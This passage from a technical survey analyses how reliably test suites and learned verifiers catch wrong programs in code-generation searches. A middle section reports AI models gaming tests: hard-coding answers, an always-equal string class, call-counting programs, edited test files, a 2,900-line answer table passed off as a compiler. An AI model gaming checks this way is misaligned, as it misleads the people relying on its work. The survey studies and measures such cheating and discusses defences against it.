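The most important assumption is that a wrong program the verifier likes is no more likely to pass the tests than any other wrong program. In the three-bin example, 1% of all samples are correct programs in the top bin and 3% are wrong programs in the top bin, a precision of 0.25. If the wrong ones pass the tests 10% of the time, the precision among top-bin programs that pass is

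0.01 / (0.01 + 0.003) = 0.77.

If they pass 60% of the time, it is only

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.018) = 0.36.

This problem doesn't show up in the overall false acceptance rate, which is still 10% if the wrong programs in the other two bins pass 7.8% of the time. The table compares the two cases for a three-turn search that runs only the top-scored program.

| Candidates per turn | Top-bin wrong programs that pass | Correct | Wrong but passing | Nothing passes |
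|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

In the last row, 54% of searches return a wrong program, even though the tests reject 90% of all wrong programs. Putting f = 0.1 into the limit T × f × (1 − q) would give a maximum of 21%. Running all 50 candidates only reduces wrong results to 49%, with 51% correct.

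The f in the formula must therefore be the share of the verifier's wrong picks that pass the tests. In this example, that share is 24% with 5 candidates per turn and 57% with 50. A developer can measure it by running the search's own selection step on tasks with trusted tests, keeping the wrong picks and counting how many pass the public tests. The number of candidates must match the real search, because a larger pool leads to more picks from the top bin.

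The verifier and the tests are likely to share mistakes, especially if the verifier's training labels came from similar tests. Even without such labels, a program that misses one edge case looks almost like a correct program and behaves like one on most inputs, so both may accept it. But the tests can also catch mistakes that only the verifier makes. For example, if it overrates long, well-commented programs that crash on the first input, the tests will reject almost all of them.

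Iyengar measured shared mistakes directly, though among language models that judge mathematics answers, not between a reward model and tests. Eight judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. A judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so that share would be about 15% if their mistakes were independent.

This is why asking more judges doesn't always help. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine calls raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the share of accepted answers that are correct on a task exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems. On the GPQA science questions,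 nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the final success rate with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

Without any assumption about the verifier, the guarantee is weak. Suppose 30% of samples are correct and the tests accept 10% of the wrong ones. Each sample then has a 7% chance of being a wrong program that passes, and the chance that 15 samples include at least one is

1 − 0.93^15 = 0.66.

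A verifier that always preferred wrong programs that pass the tests would return one in about two thirds of searches with five candidates and three turns. To bring this worst case below 5%, the tests would have to accept fewer than one wrong program in 200. Real verifiers are not this bad, but the calculation shows that most of the protection in the first table depends on the verifier and the tests making different mistakes.

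### What µCode's theorem covers

Jain and colleagues prove a performance bound for µCode, but it concerns how well the generator learns during training. For a search with T turns, they show that N rounds of training produce at least one generator π for which

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ O(T(ε + γ(N))).

J is the average total reward, and π* is an ideal expert that always writes a correct program. N is the number of training rounds here, not the number of candidates per turn. The error ε measures the gap between the expert and the best generator the model could become. The regret γ(N) measures how much worse the generators from the N rounds imitated the expert, on average, than the best single generator would have. It shrinks as N grows.

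The bound comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. A learner that sees only the situations the expert reaches doesn't learn what to do after a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses this with a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. µCode's training follows this pattern, with failed programs and their error messages as the situations.

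The reward lost to imitation errors depends on whether the expert could recover from them. If one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, the total loss can grow as T²ε. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a learner that steps off a cliff and stays at the bottom until the end. If a mistake loses at most u steps' worth of reward, Ross and colleagues' limit on the total loss is uTε. One-step recoverability means that u is 1. With µCode's three turns, the two figures are 9ε and 3ε, so recoverability matters much less than it does for a robot that acts for thousands of steps.

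Jain and colleagues state the condition in terms of the advantage A*(s, a), which is the expected reward from taking action a in situation s and then acting perfectly, minus the expected reward from acting perfectly throughout. Their definition requires A* ≤ 1. But no action can beat perfect play, so A* is never above 0 and every task meets this condition. In the cliff task, if stepping off reduces the reward by 1 in each of the next nine steps, A* is −9, which also meets the condition.

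The proof needs a limit on the size of A*, and its calculation uses one. Chen and colleagues, whose COBALT method builds on µCode, state the condition as −1 ≤ A* ≤ 0. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) also limits the absolute value of the advantage. The lower limit may be missing because of a change of sign. Ross and colleagues work with costs, where a bad action has a positive extra cost, so an upper limit is enough.

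Code generation meets the corrected condition. A search receives a reward of 1 if it finds a program that passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so one bad program can't reduce the reward by more than 1. The same limit applies to any task with a total reward between 0 and 1, even if its mistakes are permanent. A wrong program that passes the public tests is a permanent mistake because it ends the search.

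The condition also doesn't show that a real generator can recover in one turn. Jain and colleagues argue that the correct program depends only on the task, so an ideal generator could write it after any number of failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that actual models often can't, so they trained only on searches that contained at least one correct program. When they gave their trained Qwen3 8B model 572 partial searches of this kind, its next program had a hidden-test pass rate of 25%.

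The theorem also doesn't account for the verifier's errors. Its expert maximises the true reward, but µCode's training data comes from a substitute expert that picks the program with the highest learned score. If the verifier gives the highest score to the sorting program that drops repeated words, the generator can imitate the substitute expert perfectly and still write a wrong program. Neither q nor f appears in the bound, so the theorem doesn't limit how often the finished search returns a wrong program.

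Even as a statement about training, the bound offers little assurance for the published system. Jain and colleagues ran two rounds of training, but Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their analysis also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't generally have. The error ε is hard to keep small for programs because it compares the probabilities of exact texts. A generator that writes correct programs with different variable names from the expert's counts as a poor imitator.

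### Returning nothing

If the tests accept every correct program, any program that fails them is wrong. µCode returns a failing program if it reaches the turn limit, and the guarantee does not cover that program because the precision formula applies only to programs that pass.

If a search abstains when no candidate passes the tests, every program it returns has passed them. In the example with 50 candidates and three turns, 82% of the returned programs are correct if the search abstains, compared with 63% if it always returns something. The number of correct programs is the same in both cases, but a user who gets no program knows that the search failed.

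If the tests sometimes reject correct programs, the last program has a small chance of being right. With 5 candidates per turn and tests that reject 5% of correct programs, that chance is about 6%. A system could show the program to the user as an unfinished attempt, with the test it failed.

Researchers differ on what should happen when the check accepts none of the sampled programs. Iyengar's selector abstains, which the formula counts as a failure. Mukherjee and colleagues analyse two kinds of search. One continues until the check accepts an answer, and the other draws a fixed batch and returns any answer from it if the check accepts none. A benchmark that gives zero for both a wrong program and no program favours returning an unaccepted answer over abstaining, because doing so can't lower the score and may raise it.

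Abstaining loses correct work when the check often rejects it. Iyengar examined a language model that accepted proposed fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues if it rated them at least 50% likely to be correct. With only one attempt per issue, this check lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to use instead. Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold from a labelled sample selected no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, however, submitting the highest-scoring fix resolved more issues than any threshold tested.

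The turn limit involves a similar choice. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the third turn adds 4.7 percentage points of correct programs and 2.4 points of wrong ones, so it is worth taking only if a wrong program does less than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. The first turn is worth taking even if a wrong program does twelve times as much harm. Someone who will run the program without further checks might therefore prefer a lower limit, while someone who has a full test suite to run afterwards can allow more turns.

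An explicit option to stop can also save effort. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a tool for handing blocked tasks to a person, and the share of runs that used up their whole budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

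## Wrong programs that pass the tests

The error bound in the previous section depends on f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. Most of the examples there set f at 10%, but the real value varies with the tests and with the model that writes the programs. f can rise if a model sees the tests and writes a program to fit them.

### Bugs that short test lists miss

Stroebl and colleagues studied these errors by using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to filter programs and the extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to judge whether a program was correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They then counted how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

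One task asks for only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote this program:

```python
def get_positive(l):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The original tests use only whole numbers, so converting each item to an integer changes nothing. But for the list [2.5, −1], the program returns [2] instead of [2.5].

Another task asks for the difference between the first even number and the first odd number in a list. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that returns the absolute value of the difference, which is right whenever the even number is larger. For [2, 7], the answer should be −5, but the program returns 5.

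Other programs gave the right output but were too slow for the larger inputs in the extended tests. A few failures are debatable. For example, one program raised an error when given an empty list, but the extended tests required it to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues note that such tasks often don't specify how to handle these cases.

The extended tests also had faults. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the original tests, whichever model wrote it, failed the extended ones. The main cause was an error in how the extended tests compared large numbers.

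Many of the tasks analysed, but fewer than half, had weak tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

The wrong programs that passed also tended to be worse written. When the researchers asked for a particular naming style, a comment on each line or a maximum line length, these programs followed the instruction less often than correct programs did. A learned verifier could use such signs to choose among passing programs, although they are not direct evidence of correctness.

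### When unlimited samples are not enough

The previous section showed that the success rate of a search with unlimited samples can't exceed the fraction of accepted programs that are correct. This fraction varies by task, and its average over tasks is the upper limit on the generator's overall success rate.

A weaker model therefore can't match a stronger one by resampling if its ceiling is below the stronger model's single-sample accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues found that, on both benchmarks, several models would solve fewer tasks with unlimited samples filtered by the original tests than GPT-4o solves with one sample. The ceiling rose roughly linearly with a model's single-sample accuracy.

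The ceiling can be much lower than the share of all passing programs that are correct. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for each of two tasks. On the first, 900 are correct and no wrong ones pass. On the second, 20 are correct and 60 wrong ones pass. Of the 980 passing programs, 920 (94%) are correct. But a search that stops at the first passing program returns one program per task. That program is correct with probability 1 on the first task and 0.25 on the second, so the search's average success rate is only 63%.

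The argument applies to independent samples. Stroebl and colleagues did not test searches like µCode's, which use error messages to repair a program, and such feedback could raise or lower the ceiling.

### Each failed try makes a hard task more likely

Independent samples have no memory, but Stroebl and colleagues found that programs accepted on later tries were wrong more often. They explain this with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, like the one in the previous section but with values from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval:

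- 58% of tasks are easy, and a program for one is correct with probability 0.87.
- 42% of tasks are hard, and a program for one is correct with probability 0.13.
- The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones, so f = 0.25.

On the first try, the chance of returning a correct program is

0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13 = 0.56,

and the chance of returning a wrong one is

0.25 × (0.58 × 0.13 + 0.42 × 0.87) = 0.11.

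The tests reject a program for an easy task with probability 0.75 × 0.13 = 0.10, and a program for a hard task with probability 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.65. A rejection is thus almost seven times as likely on a hard task, and after one rejection the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to

(0.58 × 0.0975) / (0.58 × 0.0975 + 0.42 × 0.6525) = 17%.

The table continues the calculation. Each row covers only the searches that reach that try.

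| Try | Chance the task is easy | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.56 | 0.11 | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 42% |

By the third try, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. This happens even though the tests and the generator haven't changed, because almost all the easy tasks are no longer in the search.

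If the search continues until a program passes the tests, it ends with a correct program on 72% of tasks and a wrong one on 28%. Compared with a single try, this adds 16 percentage points of correct programs and 17 points of wrong ones. Another model whose first attempt is correct on more than 72% of tasks would beat this search without using tests.

With these values, a second try is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong program is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of a correct one, and a third only if it is less than about 0.7 times the benefit. If the harm is more than five times the benefit, even the first try does more harm than good.

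Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on the number of tries directly from their samples. They gave a search 1 point for a correct program, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 if nothing passed, and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of each model's 200 programs. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was at most five tries for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. They left out the cost of computation, which would lower the limit further.

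The reliability of accepted programs fell much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B. The slower decline made longer searches worthwhile when accepting a wrong program did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference between the models.

When a model can't solve a task, any program that passes the tests is wrong, and more attempts make such a pass more likely. If the tests accept a wrong program 5% of the time (f = 5%), sixteen attempts have a 56% chance of producing one that passes. In Bae's experiment, where problems shared a budget that averaged 16 attempts each, a 5% false acceptance rate caused most of the problems the model couldn't solve to be marked as solved with a wrong answer and removed from the pool.

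A search that continues until a program passes the tests should therefore record how many tries it took. A program that passes on the third try needs more checking than one that passes on the first, even though both passed the same tests.

### Tests miss more of a strong model's mistakes

The false acceptance rates that Iyengar measured on HumanEval's original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across ten models.

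Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but that result was about the share of accepted programs that are correct, which is also higher for stronger models.

The two rates can rise together because weaker models make more obvious mistakes. In the invented example below, each model writes 1,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct program, half of the subtly wrong ones and none of the badly wrong ones.

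| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 800 |
| Badly wrong | 720 | 140 |
| Subtly wrong | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 40 | 30 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 40/800 = 5% | 30/200 = 15% |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 200/240 = 83% | 800/830 = 96% |

The stronger model's mistakes include fewer badly wrong programs and fewer subtly wrong ones. But the badly wrong ones decrease more, proportionally, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes passes the tests.

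Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, so a stronger model's passing programs are more reliable only if its odds of being correct rise by a larger factor than f does. If a model has Vicuna-7B's f and is right only 10% of the time, 88% of its passing programs are correct. A model with GPT-4o's f would have to be right 70% of the time to match that.

The developer therefore needs to measure f again for each new generator, as well as choose a new reward-model threshold. But pass/fail tests have no threshold to raise, so the developer has to add tests that catch the new mistakes.

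### Fitting a program to the tests

So far, the wrong programs have passed because the tests happened to miss their bugs. A generator that sees the tests can also write a program that passes without attempting the task. If the public test for the sorting task is "three one five", this program passes it:

```python
def sort_numbers(text):
    if text == "three one five":
        return "one three five"
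    return text
```

*TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, lists several versions of this trick. A program may contain values copied from the tests, or `if` statements that match the tests' exact inputs. It may also implement only the functions the tests call and leave the rest empty. *TestJack* recommends checking a suspected special case by changing its input slightly. For the program above, the input "three one four" would be enough to check.

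Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. It breaks the assumption that a longer list of tests catches more wrong programs. If a share h of wrong programs is fitted to the visible tests, and the tests accept a share f₀ of the others, then

f = h + (1 − h)f₀.

With f₀ = 0.10 and h = 0.20, f is 0.28. Adding enough visible tests to cut f₀ to 0.01 lowers f only to 0.21, because fitted programs can also include the answers to the new tests.

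µCode's generator, whose prompt includes the public tests, could write such a program, and the search would accept it at once. If the verifier selects a correct program 55% of the time, as in the earlier example with five candidates, raising f from 0.10 to 0.28 lowers the precision of acceptance from 93% to 82%.

### How often models exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models do this by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. One version alters the expected output of a single test, and the other adds a second test that requires a different output for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the task description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any model whose program passed had broken the instructions.

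GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, where each task needs only one function, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected output.

The models passed the tests in different ways. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a class that compares as equal to any string, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counts its own calls and gives a different answer the second time. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files. A search can prevent this by running its own copy of the tests, but that doesn't prevent the other methods, because they are part of the program being tested.

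These rates come from tasks where no honest solution can pass the tests, which is unusual in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with their original tests unchanged. The study gave coding agents a folder containing most of the tests and checked the results with held-out tests, language-model judges and human review.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers 0.7% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so 2.1% of the time, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. On the other nine problems, the tests were faulty or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that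 models exploit tests far more often when a correct program fails them.

Claude Code also wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions for 20.7% of the clear problems. Such a program might solve small inputs correctly but return a fixed guess for large ones. They don't count these programs as reward hacking, since they may be honest partial attempts. But if one passes the tests, the tests have still missed a wrong program, whatever the motive.

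Larger projects give programs more ways to pass the tests without working as a whole. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

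Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many programs failed the held-out ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was about 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. The gap was larger for weaker models and for larger projects. In the most blatant case, an agent was supposed to submit a compiler but submitted a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers.

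The researchers treat the whole gap as reward hacking. This probably overstates the hacking, because an ordinary mistake can also make a program fail when features interact. The gap is still a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate quality. More search did not close it, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search went on. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a related failure, in which agents that could run the tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the requested library unused or missing.

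Results for the newest models are mixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined attempts that had passed SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The share of passed tasks with confirmed reward hacking rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. It was zero for GPT-6 Astra.

In many of these cases, the agent found the official solution in the project's version history, so they are better evidence of what the agents could access than of hard-coded answers. The models also ran under different conditions, but the sharp reversal still shows that a rate measured on one model is a poor predictor of its successor's rate.

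### Weak tests for real software

The developers who fixed each issue in SWE-bench wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests may miss mistakes that a different fix would introduce. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) gave early evidence of this, reporting that some passing patches (changes to a project's code) edited different files from the official fix and others were wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem by strengthening the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to write tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong fixes, and tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped from first place to fifth.

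One task concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. The fix had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The official fix converts the password to a string first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already a string, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail if the password is a number.

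These figures also give a rough false acceptance rate. If the stronger tests are right and every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, the top agent wrote wrong patches for 37.8% of the issues, and those for 16.6% of the issues passed the original tests. The original tests therefore accepted 16.6/37.8, or 44%, of its wrong patches. That is higher than the rate Iyengar measured for GPT-4o on HumanEval, although SWE-bench Verified is a much harder benchmark.

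Many wrong patches do more than the issue asks. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), 36.4% of the passing patches that were certainly incorrect were wrong because of faulty extra changes. Tests aimed at the reported bug can easily miss such changes.

The tests also reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details the task never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. If some of the top agent's rejected patches were correct, it wrote fewer wrong patches than the calculation above assumes, and the tests accepted an even larger share of the wrong ones.

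OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgment found that 4.1% of tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while software engineers found such tests in 9.4%.

Those percentages are much lower than Yu, Cao and colleagues' results suggest. These researchers strengthened the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and for a similar share of a 150-task sample from SWE-Bench Pro. But OpenAI's reviewers examined in depth only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. They were also looking for flaws serious enough to make a task unusable, and a test suite can miss a wrong patch without being that flawed.

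### Hidden tests, larger suites and less revealing feedback

Hiding the tests is the most direct defence against fitted programs. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, almost no model passed the impossible SWE-bench tasks, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored the lost performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases into the program.

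A search that repairs programs using public tests can also run a hidden test suite once at the end. The hidden suite loses much of its value if the search keeps going until a program passes it too. Suppose the hidden suite accepts 10% of wrong programs. If the search submits five different wrong programs, and their chances of passing are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes.

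Hidden tests drawn from the same list as the visible tests also have the same gaps. Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed both the visible and the held-out tests because neither set contained inputs on which they fail. SpecBench's held-out tests avoid this weakness by combining features that the visible tests check only one at a time.

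Larger test suites reduce accidental passes, and HumanEval+ shows how many bugs a small suite can miss. Larger suites help less against programs fitted to the tests if the generator can see every test. They can also contain more mistakes, like the faulty number comparison in MBPP+. A wrong test rejects correct programs and encourages cheating, so removing wrong tests may reduce both cheating and wasted attempts.

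Feedback involves a similar compromise. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, allowing several submissions and reporting the failed tests after each one raised the models' average success on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the rate at which they passed the contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. A search could instead report only the input that failed, without the expected output. For the sorting task, it would report that the program fails on "two one two", and the generator would have to work out the right answer from the task description. This would make it harder to copy expected outputs into the program, but probably also harder to repair the program.

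Models cheat less when they can report a faulty task and stop. When Zhong and colleagues gave them this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions also reduced cheating. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt but only 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test.

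A second model can also read the program and look for copied answers, which running the visible tests can't reveal. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, the best of these judges made no errors on the problems with clear requirements, although the whole experiment had only a dozen cases to find. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on single-function tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where some judges accepted a model's false claim that its change preserved compatibility with older code.

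µCode's verifier could learn to do the same job, because a program that only stores the public answers would normally fail the private tests and get the label 0 in training. But the verifier can learn this only if its training programs include such tricks, and the generators that wrote them were small models that may rarely have used any.

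## Tests written by models when none are supplied

The searches described so far use tests that came with the task, but a user often supplies only a description. A language model can then write the tests as well as the programs. Each test needs an input and an expected output, and the model can get the expected output wrong.

In the sorting task, a model that overlooks repeated words might pair the input "two one two" with the expected output "one two". This test accepts the program that drops repeated words and rejects the correct one. Tests whose inputs are too easy also let wrong programs pass, but they don't reject correct ones.

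Tests written by models can often be wrong. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write both programs and tests. About half of its tests agreed with a reference solution early in training, and nearly 88% did by the end. If the errors in different tests are independent, a correct program would pass five such tests only 3% of the time at the lower accuracy and 53% at the higher one. µCode's rule of stopping only when a program passes every test would therefore reject many correct programs. Most systems that generate tests compare programs with one another instead.

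### Where the expected output comes from

One way to get an expected output is to write a program for the task and run it on the input. A correct program would give the right output, but finding a correct program is the purpose of the search. *DuET* (2026) also has a language model work through pseudocode for the task step by step, then takes a weighted vote among the outputs from both methods. A coding mistake in the Python program need not affect the pseudocode, but a misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

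*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing a complete test for a competitive programming problem is often as hard as solving the problem. A model may be able to work out the answer for a list of four numbers, but for a list of 100,000 it needs a working program.

### Counting the tests each program passes

The simplest method runs every candidate on every generated test and keeps the one that passes the most. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an eight-round search. In each round, the model writes two programs with different strategies, writes tests for typical inputs and edge cases, and ranks the programs by how many tests they pass, breaking ties by its own judgment. It then compares the other programs with the best one and adds what went wrong to a list that guides the next round.

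On 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems, a single attempt by OpenAI's o4-mini solved 63.5%. The strategies and the list of lessons raised this to 66.5%, and running the generated tests added another 7.4 points, for 73.9%. For o3, running the tests added 10.3 points. The tests mainly improved selection, narrowing the gap between o4-mini's final choices and those of a perfect selector from 11.8 points to 4.9.

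A model's own tests can catch its mistakes, probably because writing a test requires the right answer for only one small input, while a program has to handle every input. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can still miss edge cases.

Jin and colleagues use generated tests in a loop more like µCode's, with one program and a new set of tests per turn. Training rewarded the model for the share of its tests that a reference solution passed. No reference solution is available after training, so the loop runs all the tests, including any that are wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the success rate rose from 34.8% after one turn to 36.7% after three and 38.7% after 25, and revision never broke a correct program.

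*TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the model change the tests as well as the program after a failure. The model can then fix a faulty test that a correct program failed, but it can also change a correct test so that a wrong program passes.

### Grouping programs that pass the same tests

An early method, *CodeT* (2022), uses agreement among programs to make up for bad tests. The model writes many programs and, separately, many tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group scores higher the more tests it passes and the more programs it contains, and CodeT returns any program from the top group. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran CodeT with up to 500 generated tests per problem in a comparison on HumanEval+.

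CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely behave alike. Correct programs then form a large group, while wrong ones fall into many small groups. The second assumption fails if many programs contain the same mistake.

In the invented example below, candidates A, B and C for the sorting task drop repeated words, while D and E are correct. The model has also written five tests, two of which have the wrong expected output.

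| Input | Expected output in the test | Output right? | A, B, C | D, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three one five | one three five | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| nine zero | zero nine | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| four four one | one four four | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| two one two | one two | No | Pass | Fail |
| six six | six | No | Pass | Fail |

The wrong programs pass four tests and the correct ones pass three, so counting passed tests picks a wrong program. Grouping also picks a wrong program if a group's score is its number of programs times the number of tests they pass, because the wrong group scores 3 × 4 = 12 and the correct group scores 2 × 3 = 6.

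Now suppose C is correct too. The wrong programs still pass more tests, four to three, but the group scores are now 2 × 4 = 8 for the wrong programs and 3 × 3 = 9 for the correct ones, so grouping picks a correct program. Grouping can therefore work despite bad tests when enough of the candidates are correct.

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to discard bad tests. In the original table, the leading group has three wrong programs, so such a filter could discard "four four one", the only test that exposes their mistake.

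Filtering by agreement can also remove the hardest tests. Zhu and colleagues examined a problem from rStarCoder, a synthetic collection in which a set of expected outputs is accepted if most of 16 model-written programs produce it. The task is to count the ways to plant a flowerbed with exactly n flowers of one type in a row, for n up to 30. The tests stop at n = 9, probably because the programs did not agree on larger cases. A program that tries every arrangement passes all of these tests but is far too slow for n = 30.

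### Comparing outputs without an expected answer

A search can avoid wrong expected outputs by generating only inputs. Ma and colleagues run N candidates on M inputs and write o_ij for the output of candidate i on input j. They then count how many candidates agree with it:

v_ij = number of candidates k for which o_kj = o_ij.

On each input, every candidate with the most common output gets one vote. The candidate with the most votes over all the inputs wins.

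In the table above, all five programs agree on the first two inputs. On the other three, the wrong programs, A, B and C, outnumber D and E, so they win by five votes to two. This time they win solely because they share a mistake, not because a test is faulty.

More candidates make this worse. If each candidate has a 40% chance of being correct and otherwise makes the same mistake, the correct output wins a vote among five candidates 32% of the time and a vote among 25 candidates 15% of the time.

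### Searching for inputs that separate programs

The vote also needs inputs on which right and wrong programs give different outputs, and on random inputs the outputs are often the same. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), Ma and colleagues found that voting with 16 inputs from the official tests selected much better programs than voting with 64 random inputs.

They therefore trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Agentic Verifier, to find inputs on which two given programs disagree. It can run code over several turns before submitting a short program that generates the input. During training, its reward was 1 if the two outputs differed, 0 if they matched and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules. For the two sorting programs, any valid input with a repeated word would receive a reward of 1. To choose among candidates, the system draws 512 random pairs, generates one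 input for each pair and runs every candidate on all 512 inputs for the vote.

Training the verifier mattered more than its size. On LiveCodeBench, with programs from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and 64 inputs, the trained verifier reached 82.4%. The Qwen model reached 79.5% when it searched for inputs itself without special training. The trained verifier's advantage over random inputs was largest on hard problems. On the medium problems of OJBench, a set of contest problems, random inputs did slightly better with one of the two generators, at 82.7% against 80.0%.

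If two programs give different outputs on the same input, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. In one case, two programs both passed the official tests, but on a new input the first returned 159 and the second 167. The researchers traced the error to the second program, which ignored a rule that only neighbouring numbers can be removed. The automatic vote involves no such analysis and would follow the majority.

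### Judging one program at a time

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that judges programs without a vote. It reads the task and a single candidate program, and can write and run its own tests. It returns a verdict of either "accepted" or a type of failure. If the verdict is a failure, it also returns a diagnosis and usually a short program that generates a counterexample, an input on which the candidate should fail.

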